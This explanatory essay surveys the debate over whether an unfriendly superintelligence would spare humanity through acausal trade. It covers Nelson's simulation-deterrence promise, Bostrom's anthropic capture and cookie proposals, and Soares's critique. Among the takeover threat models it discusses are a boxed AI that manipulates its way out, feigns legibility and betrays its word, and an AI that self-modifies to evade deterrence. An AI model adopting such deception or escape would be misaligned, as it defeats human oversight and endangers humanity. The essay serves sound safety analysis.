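# Would an unfriendly AI spare humanity to trade acausally with distant friendly AIs?

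## The proposed bargain and the ideas behind it

Several writers on decision theory and artificial intelligence have asked whether an AI that cares nothing for humans might let them live as part of a trade with other AIs it will never meet. In the proposed bargain, an AI that wants, say, paperclips takes control of the Earth and everything its machines can reach, but leaves humans a planet. Somewhere else, people have built an AI that shares human values, and it turns some of its own matter into paperclips. The two AIs can never exchange signals, but each does its part because it predicts that the other's cooperation depends on its own. Rolf Nelson proposed an early version in 2007 as a way to deter a rogue AI. Nate Soares argued in 2022 that people who expect such a deal to save them have misunderstood the decision theory behind it.

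*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. An unfriendly AI is a superintelligence whose goals give no weight to human welfare, though it need not be malicious. A friendly AI is a superintelligence that acts on human values. The reachable universe is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever obtain, and either AI would draw on it for its side of the trade.

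### Why an indifferent AI would use the Earth

The standard example of an unfriendly AI is the paperclip maximizer, which values only the number of paperclips that exist. Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team that creates one by mistake when designing a goal system. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, explains that the machine seeks matter and energy to make more paperclips, along with any science that helps it colonize other galaxies. It also keeps its goal, since it would make fewer paperclips if the goal changed. Humans are another source of matter for it, "made of atoms it can use for something else".

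Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI would not spare the Earth merely because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would lose it about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. That is like $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault, who does not give a stranger $77 just because he is rich. Humans could not easily trade their work for the sunlight either. The economists' law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both go on existing. An AI that can get more out of the sunlight than humans can offer for it does better to take the sunlight.

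Sparing humanity would take an even smaller share of the whole reachable universe. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, and that keeping humans only as uploads, meaning digital emulations of their brains, might take a trillionth. A commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable galaxies may still be an entire galaxy, and that an AI which values every galaxy equally would want that one too. The objection looks right for a true paperclip maximizer, because even a tiny share of those resources would make a great many paperclips, and someone would have to compensate the AI for losing them.

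### Choosing when someone has predicted the choice

A reward from a place beyond all contact seems useless as an incentive, because nothing the unfriendly AI does can cause it. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether that is a good reason to ignore it. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time put the million in box B if, and only if, she expected the agent to leave box A behind.

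Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. It recommends taking both boxes, because the million is either already in box B or not, and taking both yields an extra $1,000 in either case. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that the predictor foresees this reasoning, so the agent typically finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000. People who take only box B get $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for those who take both.

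The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Two players who cannot communicate each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting brings $1,000 more whatever the other player does, so two causal reasoners both defect and get $1,000 each. But if the players are psychological twins, who reason in the same way from the same considerations, they will make the same choice, and each will get $1,000,000 if that choice is to cooperate. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the twin's choice in place of the prediction.

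Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, in which an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. They compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator influences the other, but anyone who sees one add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336 can be fairly sure what the other will display for the same sum. They call this subjunctive dependence. Functional decision theory belongs to a family called logical decision theory, which also includes timeless and updateless decision theory. Agents that follow these theories choose as if they were settling the output of their decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

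Correlation alone would not make the bargain work. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Smokers there get cancer more often, but abstaining would not protect anyone, because the lesion does not depend on anyone's reasoning. A predictor's action, however, does depend on the reasoning of the agent it predicts. So whether the friendly AI makes paperclips must depend on what the unfriendly AI would decide. A friendly AI that made paperclips regardless would get nothing in return.

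Defenders of causal decision theory answer that Newcomb's predictor just rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she considers only which boxes the agent will take, and that any agent can take just one box. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the bargain requires a paperclip maximizer that rejects causal decision theory, because one that reasoned causally would see no point in it.

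The bargain also asks for something harder than leaving a box on a table, since the unfriendly AI already knows that it has won. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, isolates the difficulty. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have paid out $10,000, but only to someone who would hand over the $100 after tails. Paying now brings no benefit at all. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth

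0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. The agent has no chance to promise anything in advance, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent following causal decision theory refuses to pay, and so does one following evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. An agent following updateless decision theory pays, because it keeps to the policy that looked best before the toss. The unfriendly AI is like the person who sees tails. Sparing the Earth corresponds to paying the $100, and heads corresponds to a world where humans built a friendly AI.

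One reader of Nesov's post countered with No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. The best policy depends on how likely an agent is to meet each one. With Nesov's payoffs, paying Omega is still better as long as the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about one third. An unfriendly AI has the same problem on a larger scale, since distant agents might reward it for sparing humans or for doing something else.

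### Trade, threats, goodwill and correlation

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents that cannot communicate, in which each does its part because it predicts that the other's part depends on it. LessWrong's *acausal trade*, an entry in the discussion forum's wiki, adds that the agents need not resemble each other or share goals. Neither needs to know that the other exists, because each can estimate how probable a suitable partner is and scale its effort to match. The entry's toy example has one agent that mainly needs time and another that mainly needs space. In a world with plenty of space but little time, the agent that needs time can do little for itself but a lot for the other. Both gain if each agrees to help the other when its own world suits the other's needs better. The paperclip bargain relies on a similar mismatch, because a planet means few paperclips to one party and billions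 of lives to the other.

No court or reputation enforces such a deal. But if the unfriendly AI would take what it was offered and kill everyone anyway, a partner good enough at predicting its choices will foresee this and withhold its side of the deal. LessWrong acknowledges that this is demanding, since both agents must be able to predict each other's behavior and the weaker one must have something the stronger one wants enough to trade for.

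A threat also works through prediction, but the threatener undertakes to make the other party worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other, often at some loss to itself. A friendly AI that declines to trade just makes no paperclips. The distinction matters because, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, agents that follow functional decision theory resist extortion.

An AI with a slight liking for humans might spare them for its own satisfaction, without getting anything in return. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts this goodwill as a separate reason why people might survive. Following logical decision theory would not give an AI such a liking. A paperclip maximizer that followed it would cooperate where cooperation yields more paperclips and defect everywhere else.

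Acausal trade differs from cooperation that rests only on correlated choices, though the two are easily confused. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter devised. Twenty people who think alike receive the same letter. Anyone who answers C earns each of the other nineteen $2, and anyone who answers D gets $5. Each player ends up with $38 if all answer C, but only $5 if all answer D. A player who expects the others to reason as she does should therefore answer C. Oesterheld applies this to civilizations that will never be in contact. A civilization that promotes others' values when it can do so at little sacrifice makes it more likely that similar reasoners elsewhere do the same.

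The scheme doesn't require anyone to repay help. In one of Oesterheld's variants, the players stand in a long line and each can help only those further down. Cooperating still makes sense for a player who doesn't know her place in the line, because the people ahead of her are probably reasoning the same way. This scheme relies on similarity between agents. In acausal trade, as Oesterheld describes it, each agent instead has a model of the other, perhaps its source code, and cooperates if and only if the other does. Such trade can lead to an endless loop, because each agent must predict its own choice to predict the other's. Oesterheld cites a 2014 result by Barasz and colleagues that programs able to read each other's code can sometimes escape the loop.

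He also works out how much a weak connection costs. Suppose that two agents face the same choice, between a benefit *b* for oneself and a benefit *B* for the other. Cooperation is worthwhile if

*B* > *b* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D))

where P(C|C) is the probability that the other cooperates if this agent does, and P(C|D) is the probability that it cooperates if this agent defects. When the two choices always match, the divisor is 1 and any net gain will do. When they match 80 percent of the time, the divisor is 0.6, and *B* must be more than 1.67 times *b*.

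### Where the distant AIs could be

The partner may be physically far away. Oesterheld quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called an infinite space the simplest and most popular cosmological model. Such a space would probably contain many civilizations too far apart for light ever to pass between them, and some of these might build friendly AIs.

Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own coexisting branch of history. In some of the branches that split off from this one, the same humanity may have built a friendly AI, which could be the trading partner. Some branches count more than others in an agent's calculations, and how much a branch or possible world counts is its branch weight (also called measure, or amplitude squared). The many-worlds interpretation is contested. Oesterheld cites tentative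 polls in which between 10 and 50 percent of physicists agreed with it.

Or the partner may live in a world that could have existed but does not. Nesov meant his coin this way, and he added a postscript in which it lands tails in nearly all quantum branches, to rule out appeals to a real payment elsewhere. For the trade to work when the partner makes the paperclips in a real region or branch, the unfriendly AI must care about paperclips it will never see. If the partner's world never came about, the AI must also keep valuing outcomes it knows to be unreal, as an agent following updateless decision theory does. Oesterheld expects that some AIs will not care about distant universes at all, and nobody could reward such an AI from afar.

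### The argument in five premises

For the bargain to save anyone, five things have to be true.

1. The two AIs' choices depend on each other. The friendly AI pays only if it predicts that the unfriendly AI spares humans, and the unfriendly AI spares them only if it predicts payment.
2. The friendly AI can pay more than the humans cost, once the unfriendly AI has allowed for the weight of the worlds on each side.
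3. The friendly AI wants to pay, given everything else it could do with the same resources.
4. It can tell which AI to pay and in what. Paperclips are only a stand-in, and the real goal of an AI that went wrong may be hard to guess from another universe.
5. No other use of the resources outbids the deal. Other distant agents may want the Earth's matter for purposes of their own, and they can make offers too.

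The second premise allows a calculation. The weights below are an illustration and nobody's estimate. Suppose that the unfriendly AI's goals are linear in resources, so that twice the matter is worth twice as much to it. Sparing humans costs it a share of the reachable universe in each world that an unfriendly AI controls, and earns it a share in each world that a friendly AI controls. The deal pays if

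weight of friendly worlds × share paid > weight of unfriendly worlds × share given up

With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the friendly AI must offer more than nine times the resources that the unfriendly AI gives up to spare humanity. If sparing humans takes a billionth of the unfriendly AI's reachable universe, the friendly AI has to turn a little over nine billionths of its own into paperclips.

A friendly AI must give more in return when its giving depends only weakly on whether humans are spared, as in Oesterheld's formula. If sparing humans makes the friendly AI only 60 percentage points more likely to give something in return, it must give more than fifteen times what the unfriendly AI gives up. Diminishing returns can reduce the amount required. A goal has diminishing returns if each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. If that holds within each world separately,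 the unfriendly AI gives up the units it values least and gets paperclips in worlds that had hardly any, where it values them most. With linear goals, the deal is also limited because a friendly AI cannot give more than everything it has. If sparing humans takes a billionth of the unfriendly AI's resources, even a perfectly predictable deal fails once friendly worlds carry less than a billionth of the weight of unfriendly ones.

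## From deterring a rogue AI to trading with it, 2007 to 2015

In 2007, Rolf Nelson posted a proposal to SL4, a mailing list on the future of AI, for making an unfriendly AI unsure whether it was living in the real world or in a test. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, calls it the most explicit proposal for controlling a future AI by sending it a message now. Nelson's proposal did not involve trade between distant worlds, but by 2010 other writers had turned the threat into a bargain.

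### Nelson's two promises

Nelson supposed that in 2040 people would either build a friendly AI or accidentally release an unfriendly one whose goal is to perform some calculation C to 400 decimal places. In the second case, the AI has absorbed the internet and is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, killing everyone as a side effect. Nelson asked what someone in 2007 could do to stop it, assuming that nothing they did would change the odds of either outcome.

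His answer was a very public promise. If the friendly AI arrives, Nelson will wait until about 2050 and then ask it to create a copy of the unfriendly AI that might have existed. The copy will have the beliefs, goals and observations that the original would have had, and it will run until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If it chooses to, Nelson will shut it down, and it will never calculate C. If it rewrites itself to be friendly and calculates C harmlessly, he will let it finish. A real unfriendly AI in 2040 will have read this promise and can't be sure that it isn't the copy, so it may spare humanity.

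In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson cites a philosophical precedent for the argument, a 2004 paper by Adam Elga. In it, Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender, since he may be the duplicate, but is "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. Nelson guesses that Elga would not surrender if this happened to him. Nelson admits that people dismiss arguments like this, and asks only whether an AI might accept one.

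Nelson also calculated the probability of being in a simulation above which the AI should choose restraint. In his example, a real AI scores 1 if it seizes the world with no regard for anyone, and 0.999 if it seizes the world but leaves people their autonomy wherever that is safe. A simulated copy scores 0 if it is ruthless and 0.999 if it is restrained. If *p* is the probability that the AI is the copy, ruthlessness has an expected score of 1 − *p* and restraint has 0.999, so restraint is better once *p* exceeds 0.001. The threshold is this low because restraint lowers the real AI's score by only 0.001.

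Nelson's second promise left the details to the machines, which would be smarter than he was. In 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise he could have made in 2007 would have worked best, and then act as if he had made it. He later generalized this into an "Open Promise", which covers only promises that would take at most about a hundred-thousandth of humanity's future resources and raise humanity's expected utility by at least the same fraction. Lowering the chance of humanity's destruction from 50 percent to just under 49.9995 percent would be a large enough gain.

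This second promise is already close to acausal trade, because nobody tells the unfriendly AI the terms and it has to predict what a friendly AI would choose. The weak point, as Turchin notes, is that the unfriendly AI may not believe that Nelson will have access to a friendly AI in 2050, that a friendly AI could model it, or that anyone will build a friendly AI at all.

### Whether the threat would work

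Commenters on LessWrong debated the scheme in 2010. One argued that an unfriendly AI could modify itself, before it first looked at the outside world, so that it no longer understood such threats. Anyone who simulated it would see this commitment first and realize that threatening it was pointless. Another replied that the simulator might carry out the shutdown anyway, and that an AI which foresaw this might decide not to modify itself. A third put the choice in a formula. Modification is worthwhile for the AI if

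Pb × Pn > Pg

where Pb is the probability that it completes its calculation if it converts the Earth, Pg is the probability that it does so without converting the Earth, and Pn is the probability that it is not in a simulation. A modified AI always converts the Earth, so it succeeds with probability Pb if it is real and never if it is simulated. An unmodified AI leaves the Earth alone and succeeds with probability Pg in both cases.

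With Pb = 0.99 and Pg = 0.9, modification is worthwhile only if Pn is above 0.9 / 0.99, or about 0.909. The threat therefore works on an AI that thinks the chance it is in Nelson's simulation is more than about 9.1 percent. If sparing the Earth were less of a handicap and Pg were 0.989, a chance of about 0.1 percent would be enough.

The same formula suggests that the objection is weaker than it looks. An AI that understood the threat perfectly would compare the same two quantities and convert the Earth under the same condition. Modifying itself would gain it nothing unless doing so discouraged people from running the simulations.

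In these discussions, JoshuaZ, a regular commenter on the site, and others objected that there are too many possible AIs for anyone to promise to simulate every one. Even among AIs that want to finish some calculation, one might want large Mersenne primes, another the digits of pi, and another a constant that only a few mathematicians care about. A defender of the scheme replied that a random sample would be enough, as long as it came from roughly the right distribution. The objector answered that, with so many possible goals, each AI should still think it unlikely that anyone had simulated it.

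But the number of possible goals cancels out. A goal that is rare among simulated AIs is just as rare among real ones, so an AI can't use its goal to work out whether it is simulated. Suppose, for illustration, that friendly worlds have a weight of 0.1 and unfriendly worlds 0.9, and that each friendly world simulates one unfriendly AI drawn at random. An AI that gives equal credence to equally weighted copies of itself should then see a 10 percent chance that it is simulated, whatever its goal. That is just enough to deter the AI with Pg = 0.9. With ten simulations in each friendly world, the chance rises to about 53 percent. The friendly AI still has to guess the distribution of goals well, because an AI whose goal it never thinks of runs no risk of being simulated.

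A more serious difficulty is that a paperclip maximizer might not count simulated paperclips as paperclips. It would then reason that if it is real, it should destroy humanity to make paperclips from the matter, and if it is simulated, nothing it does will change the number of paperclips. The defender conceded the point and said that the AI must be satiable, meaning that some limited achievement would satisfy it completely. One example is finishing a calculation, which has the further advantage of being real even inside a simulation, because actual hardware has to carry it out.

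This also answered a commenter who would have defied the simulator on principle. The commenter argued that a copy and its original can agree that only what happens to the original matters, so the copy should accept its punishment. An AI that only wants C calculated has no reason to agree to that, because C would be just as finished if it were calculated inside the simulation as outside it.

People also disagreed about whether anyone could build a convincing enough simulation. Some thought a very capable AI would notice discrepancies, or would learn from the physics it observed that detailed simulations were impractical. Others pointed out that an AI that has only ever lived in a simplified world doesn't know how much detail to expect.

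Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, had already listed several ways for the scheme to fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or its builders might have programmed it to assume that its world was real. Michael Vassar added in the comments that the AI might find some other kind of simulation more likely, one that doesn't reward friendly behavior. Nelson thought that people would have to be pretty lucky for the strategy to work, but that it might be worth attempting given the stakes.

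*Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) added to his list. Perhaps nobody would bother to run the simulations once things had turned out well, or the ethical rules of the time would forbid creating the copies. The AI might also treat the scheme as coercion and ignore it as a matter of policy, an objection that decision theorists later pressed much harder. Finally, humans might be unable to offer a large enough reward if the AI's utility is linear in the share of the cosmos it controls and even a tiny change to its plans carries some minimum loss or risk.

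### From a threat to an exchange

Nelson's first promise works only on an AI that is unsure where it is. In 2010, a LessWrong commenter noticed that a straightforward trade doesn't require this uncertainty. An unfriendly AI that knew it was real could still spare people, accepting a worse result for its calculation, if the people who won in other quantum branches ran the calculation for it there. The AI would have to find the deal credible and care about what happens in distant branches.

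The commenter called this "the corner case of a corner case" and worried that satisfying every unfriendly AI that might have won could use up everything the friendly AI had. Posters on SL4 had already reworked Nelson's proposal in a similar way, with friendly and unfriendly AIs all simulating one another and cooperating without any of them having to move first.

LessWrong's *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* (2010) contains a longer discussion of the trade. Vladimir Nesov, who had described counterfactual mugging the year before, started it by claiming that even a slight divergence between an AI's values and human values would mean an astronomical loss. Carl Shulman objected that this depends on how much people gain from additional resources. He asked whether getting the whole reachable universe was really a hundred times better than getting 1 percent of it. If human goals have diminishing returns,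 he argued, a small share may be enough, and an unfriendly AI might concede one in a negotiated surrender or because humans were useful as bargaining chips in acausal trade with other civilizations.

Wei Dai thought it was, because a friendly AI with more resources can also trade more. He argued that diminishing returns should not apply across possible worlds. Expected utility adds up the value of each world, weighted by its probability, so a good outcome in one world doesn't make a good outcome in another less valuable. Some worlds might also have vastly more resources than this one, and whoever owns those resources might trade a small share of them for a large share of what a friendly AI here controls. Most of what the friendly AI achieved might come from such deals.

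Both arguments affect how much a friendly AI would offer an unfriendly one to spare humans. If Shulman is right that people are easily satisfied, the friendly AI has plenty of resources left over to trade, and even a small concession from the unfriendly AI is worth a lot to the friendly one. If Dai is right, those resources are not spare, because the friendly AI could trade them for something else from someone with more to offer.

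Nesov observed that comparative advantage does not protect humans from an AI on Earth, but does apply between parties in different worlds. An AI in another world can't take anything from this one, however powerful it is, so even a weak party still has something to trade.

Nesov at first denied that bargaining could help people after an unfriendly AI had won, because people would then control nothing. Shulman reminded him that Nelson's scheme requires someone friendly to be in control only in some of the worlds that the unfriendly AI considers possible. Benevolent aliens might even reward the AI. Nesov accepted this and recast Nelson's idea as counterfactual mugging, with the friendly AI that people might have built taking the role of Omega.

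He drew the surprising conclusion that, by human values, a world with an unfriendly AI is better than one where a catastrophe has left no AI, because the empty world contains nobody for a friendly AI to trade with. He still considered it much worse than even a small chance of a friendly AI. He also argued against making unfriendly AI more likely at the expense of friendly AI, since unfriendly AIs have a reason to make concessions only because friendly AIs exist in other worlds. Phil Goetz objected to treating every future without a single dominant AI as a disaster, because nobody had investigated how an economy of many independent agents would compare.

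Another commenter suggested building an unfriendly AI and keeping it locked away, to release if some other catastrophe became certain. The commenter admitted that this "can easily go wrong". The plan would also make sense only to someone very confident in acausal trade, and Nesov himself soon lacked that confidence.

Dai worried about the enormous number of possible traders and asked how they would "find" each other. Nesov replied that people face a similarly enormous number of possible futures and still act sensibly, because they can aim at many outcomes at once without singling one out, and that an AI could likewise trade without knowing exactly whom it was trading with. JoshuaZ asked whether only a much smaller number of those futures carry much weight.

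Nesov later agreed the analogy was bad. He no longer thought trade across all possible worlds was probably feasible, though he still considered it possible in theory. His ranking of outcomes can still hold, because even a small chance of trade makes an unfriendly AI slightly better than nothing, all else being equal. He kept the ranking as a best guess, with much less confidence, and couldn't see how anyone would use it.

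### Later threads on LessWrong

LessWrong's wiki gained an entry on acausal trade in March 2012. Nesov's comparison came up again in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, a thread about whether it is better for everything in the solar system to die or for a paperclip maximizer alone to survive. One participant thought the paperclip maximizer "maybe, a bit" better than extinction, because it might trade with human values. But it would also prevent intelligent life from evolving again, and the participant was not sure whether that loss would outweigh the gains from trade.

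Most of the others ignored trade. Some valued the machine as a memorial to humanity or as a being whose desires could be satisfied, and some thought its existence would be worse than nothing.

Commenters also considered what would happen with many traders. One argued that an AI would favor its own values and those of its more useful partners at the expense of less useful ones. Minds that are more likely to exist, or whose goals are easier to satisfy, would do best. Another reported an argument from a LessWrong meetup in Seattle that, in a big enough universe, all AIs that trade acausally would act as if they shared a single utility function, but suspected it contained a mistake. If the argument were right, whether an AI spared humans would depend less on its own goal than on how much friendly AIs could offer compared with other traders.

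The 2015 post *Acausal trade barriers* reduces the trade to a small game. Clippy values only paperclips and Stapley values only staples, and neither can affect the other. Each can make either one of the items it values or ten of the items the other values. Since they know they are identical apart from their goals, each can expect the other to choose as it does. Both therefore make the other's items, and each gets ten of the items it values instead of one.

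Oesterheld's formula does not require the players' choices to match perfectly. If each player chooses between a benefit of ten to the other and a benefit of one to itself, cooperation is worthwhile when their choices match more than 55 percent of the time. However, the game leaves out the difficulties that worried Dai, because each player already knows that the other exists and what it wants.

### Bostrom's two proposals of 2014

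In 2014, Bostrom wrote about both deterring a rogue AI and trading with it. His book *Superintelligence* describes anthropic capture, in which an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for a LessWrong reading group, lists this among his methods for limiting what an AI can do, alongside confining the AI and setting tripwires that shut it down. Anthropic capture is Nelson's idea without the public promise, and the 2024 post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces it back to him.

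*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a way to use acausal trade on purpose. Bostrom doubted that an ordinary paperclip maximizer would trade, because it might value only the paperclips it had made itself, or dismiss simulations and other far-fetched possibilities. So he proposed that programmers who were unsure of getting an AI's main goal right should add a second goal that makes it want something from distant AIs.

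In his example, the AI wants alien superintelligences to make "cookies", small objects such as a particular one-megabyte data file. It can't make them on the aliens' behalf, but the aliens can make them using almost no resources, and in return they get some influence over what the AI does. Aliens with somewhat human-friendly values might use that influence to help people on Earth. They would probably know nothing about the individuals who live here, but the local AI would know about them.

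The cookie also partly answers Dai's question about how partners find each other. It should be hard for a human-level civilization to discover but easy for a superintelligence to guess. The guess need not be exact, since a superintelligence could make a septillion different cookies if each took no more resources than a floppy disk.

Bostrom combines the two goals, leaving aside a negligible extra term, as

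U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

where U₁ is the value of the main goal and is not negative, U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that have made a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. He imagines that the attempt to give the AI human values has failed and produced a paperclip maximizer with 100 billion galaxies. With γ = 0.1, he writes, it would give up as many as a billion galaxies to persuade 1 percent of the alien AIs to make cookies. Suppose that the aliens capture only 1 percent of this, that only 1 percent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have only 1 percent of the influence among that group. Humans would still get a thousand galaxies.

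The formula supports only a tenth of that. Raising U₂ from 0 to 0.01 multiplies the AI's utility by 1.001, so if paperclips are proportional to galaxies, the AI would give up only about 0.1 percent of its galaxies, or 100 million. The humans' share would then be a hundred galaxies, which is still far more than a planet. But they would get it only if the programmers managed to give the AI a desire for cookies despite getting its main goal wrong.

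## Soares's 2022 argument and his exchanges with Christiano

In October 2022, Nate Soares published a post on LessWrong arguing that decision theory gives people no reason to expect nice things from an unfriendly AI. He was answering a suggestion he kept hearing, most recently in a tweet by Will Eden, that a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons. An agent following logical decision theory cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. Soares thought people had seen that such agents cooperate with one another and had mistaken this for friendliness.

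### Boxes, rocks and locked-up AIs

Soares begins with a variation on Newcomb's problem. An entity called Omicron puts $1 million in box A and $1,000 in box B, without trying to predict anything, and lets the agent take either or both. An agent following logical decision theory takes both, because the contents don't depend on its choice. In the standard problem with the same prizes, it would take only box A if the predictor were right more than 50.05 percent of the time. The agent therefore gives up the $1,000 only if the contents depend on its choice, but that dependence can be very weak.

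For the same reason, the agent defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Soares allows that if a tenth of the agent's opponents are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would also cooperate with a rock, the agent does better to cooperate with rocks too. The right choice depends on which opponents the agent expects to meet and how much they can offer. Soares doubts that many distant minds punish defection against rocks, or that together they could offer a paperclip maximizer as much as half the reachable universe.

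Soares thinks humans would be in the position of the rock. In his example, people have a paperclip maximizer locked in a computer and offer to release it in return for half the universe. He expects it would manipulate its way out, but sets this aside. The people inspect it, give it a 50 percent chance of keeping its word, and decide that a quarter of the universe in expectation is better than they would get from the next AI. But they would also have released a treacherous AI, because it would have looked the same to them. The AI therefore loses nothing by breaking its word, and it gets twice as many paperclips.

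An AI that meant to keep its word would want to make its mind easy to read, but it would have an even stronger incentive to make its mind only seem easy to read. Soares imagines it adding an obscure component that an alien superintelligence can understand but humans can't, and cooperating only with those who understand that component. It could then betray humans and still trade with everyone else. To rule this out, people would have to understand AI minds so well that, in his view, they could probably build a friendly AI instead.

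The AI might also get a better offer from another AI. In one commenter's example, the first AI wants paperclips and the next AI in line for release wants staples. If humans insist on half the universe, the first AI can refuse and stay locked up, on the understanding that the second will turn three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and one-quarter into staples. Both AIs do better than if the first had accepted the humans' terms.

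### Asking for only a star system

A star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so it might seem a small thing to ask of an AI. If people released the AI only because it would later give them a star system, then an AI that intended to keep it would never have been released. Giving people the star system is therefore worthwhile if the AI thinks there is more than a 10⁻²⁴ chance that their decision depended on its choice in this way.

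Soares thinks a superintelligence could become confident enough that its release didn't depend on whether it would spare humanity. It would need evidence equivalent to about 80 fair coin tosses, and it could use a star's worth of resources to study the people who released it. Brain scans might show that they never looked at the relevant part of its code. Soares accepts that people may be more likely to release friendly AIs than unfriendly ones, but he argues that an AI that knows its own code only needs to consider whether people could tell what that particular code would do.

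But the argument works only if the coin tosses are independent. An AI with a mistaken theory of human judgment would not correct it by looking at more brain scans, and 10⁻²⁴ allows almost no chance of such a mistake. Soares calls his conclusion a guess. The argument is much stronger against a request for half the universe, where ordinary confidence is enough. It also concerns only the people who released the AI, and does not show whether someone elsewhere would trade for humanity's survival.

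### Promising a reward or a punishment

People might instead promise to repay the AI. If it gives them half the universe, they will use their half to run many copies of it, so that it can't tell whether it is the original, and reward it with paperclips for treating them well. An AI that spares people should then think that it is probably one of the copies. Soares supposes that the reward is 1 percent of the universe and compares the two options:

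keep everything: 1

give up half and get the reward: 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51

The AI keeps everything, because any reward would come out of the half it gave up, and people can't make the deal worthwhile while keeping anything for themselves. Running more copies of the AI doesn't help, because a paperclip maximizer values paperclips, not copies of itself. A trading partner in another world would not have to take the reward from that half, because it would have its own resources.

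Nelson's first promise was to punish betrayal. Soares considers a version in which the AI cares only about its own sensory reward, which he thinks would be hard to arrange. In the few worlds where people survive, they run an enormous number of copies of the AI and give a reward of 0 to any that betray them. Almost every copy then lives in one of those worlds, so betrayal looks likely to earn a reward of 0.

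Soares replies that this is a threat, and that giving in to threats attracts more of them. In his illustration, an AI that gives in ends up with many copies that get an average reward of 0.5. An AI that never gives in very probably exists only once, with a reward of 1, because nobody has a reason to threaten it.

Soares also answers the objection that people might be stubborn enough to carry out the punishment anyway. He says they would have to do so knowing for certain that it changes nothing, and anyone who defends the plan because it might work isn't that stubborn. If they would punish the AI whatever it did, it has no reason to change its behavior. He admits that an AI could give in to a truly stubborn threatener, provided that nobody else it might meet would then make themselves just as stubborn to exploit it, but he expects that others would. The refusal therefore depends partly on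 a guess about what other agents exist. One commenter objected that the AI is also implicitly threatening humans, and that it is hard to define what counts as a threat.

### Payers in other worlds and nearby aliens

Soares has a different answer to the hope that friendly AIs in other universes will trade for humanity's survival. Making paperclips takes the fewest resources in a universe where a paperclip maximizer is already at work, and supporting a flourishing civilization takes the fewest in a universe with a friendly AI. Distant friendly AIs that want more flourishing civilizations should therefore build them at home. This argument works well if those AIs want as many happy people as possible, but less well if they want the people now living on Earth to survive, since they can't get that anywhere else. A commenter also thought the overhead of trading between universes might be quite small.

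The AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation whose creators will reward it for being nice to humans. Soares sees no particular reason to expect this. The creators could just as well reward it for pursuing its own goals skillfully, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Even if some of them care about humans, they could spend their resources on many other things, and he asks why they would choose humans over "giant gold obelisks".

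Soares finds another kind of trade more plausible. Before destroying humanity, the AI might scan people's brains and store the scans in case it later meets aliens who want them. Compassionate aliens might buy the scans with resources that the AI can turn into paperclips, and then give the people somewhere to live. This would be an ordinary sale between parties that can meet, so it wouldn't require logical decision theory, but it would still depend on the aliens being kind. Soares thinks that anyone hoping for rescue through trade should discuss this scenario first. A commenter noted that aliens who think a person survives only if the body does might pay to keep humans physically alive, but that aliens with frightening values might make offers too.

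### Whether Yudkowsky had encouraged the idea

Later, in the comments under the post, Wei Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the view Soares was attacking. Yudkowsky doubted it, and thought he would have said only that such agents coordinate well with each other, "and not so with us". Dai then quoted an old comment in which Yudkowsky had argued that "smart" players would cooperate even on rounds where nobody could observe them, because less smart players would otherwise predict their defection. Dai argued that if this applied to humans, people who could not solve the alignment problem should "cooperate" by building an unfriendly AI, which should then treat them well.

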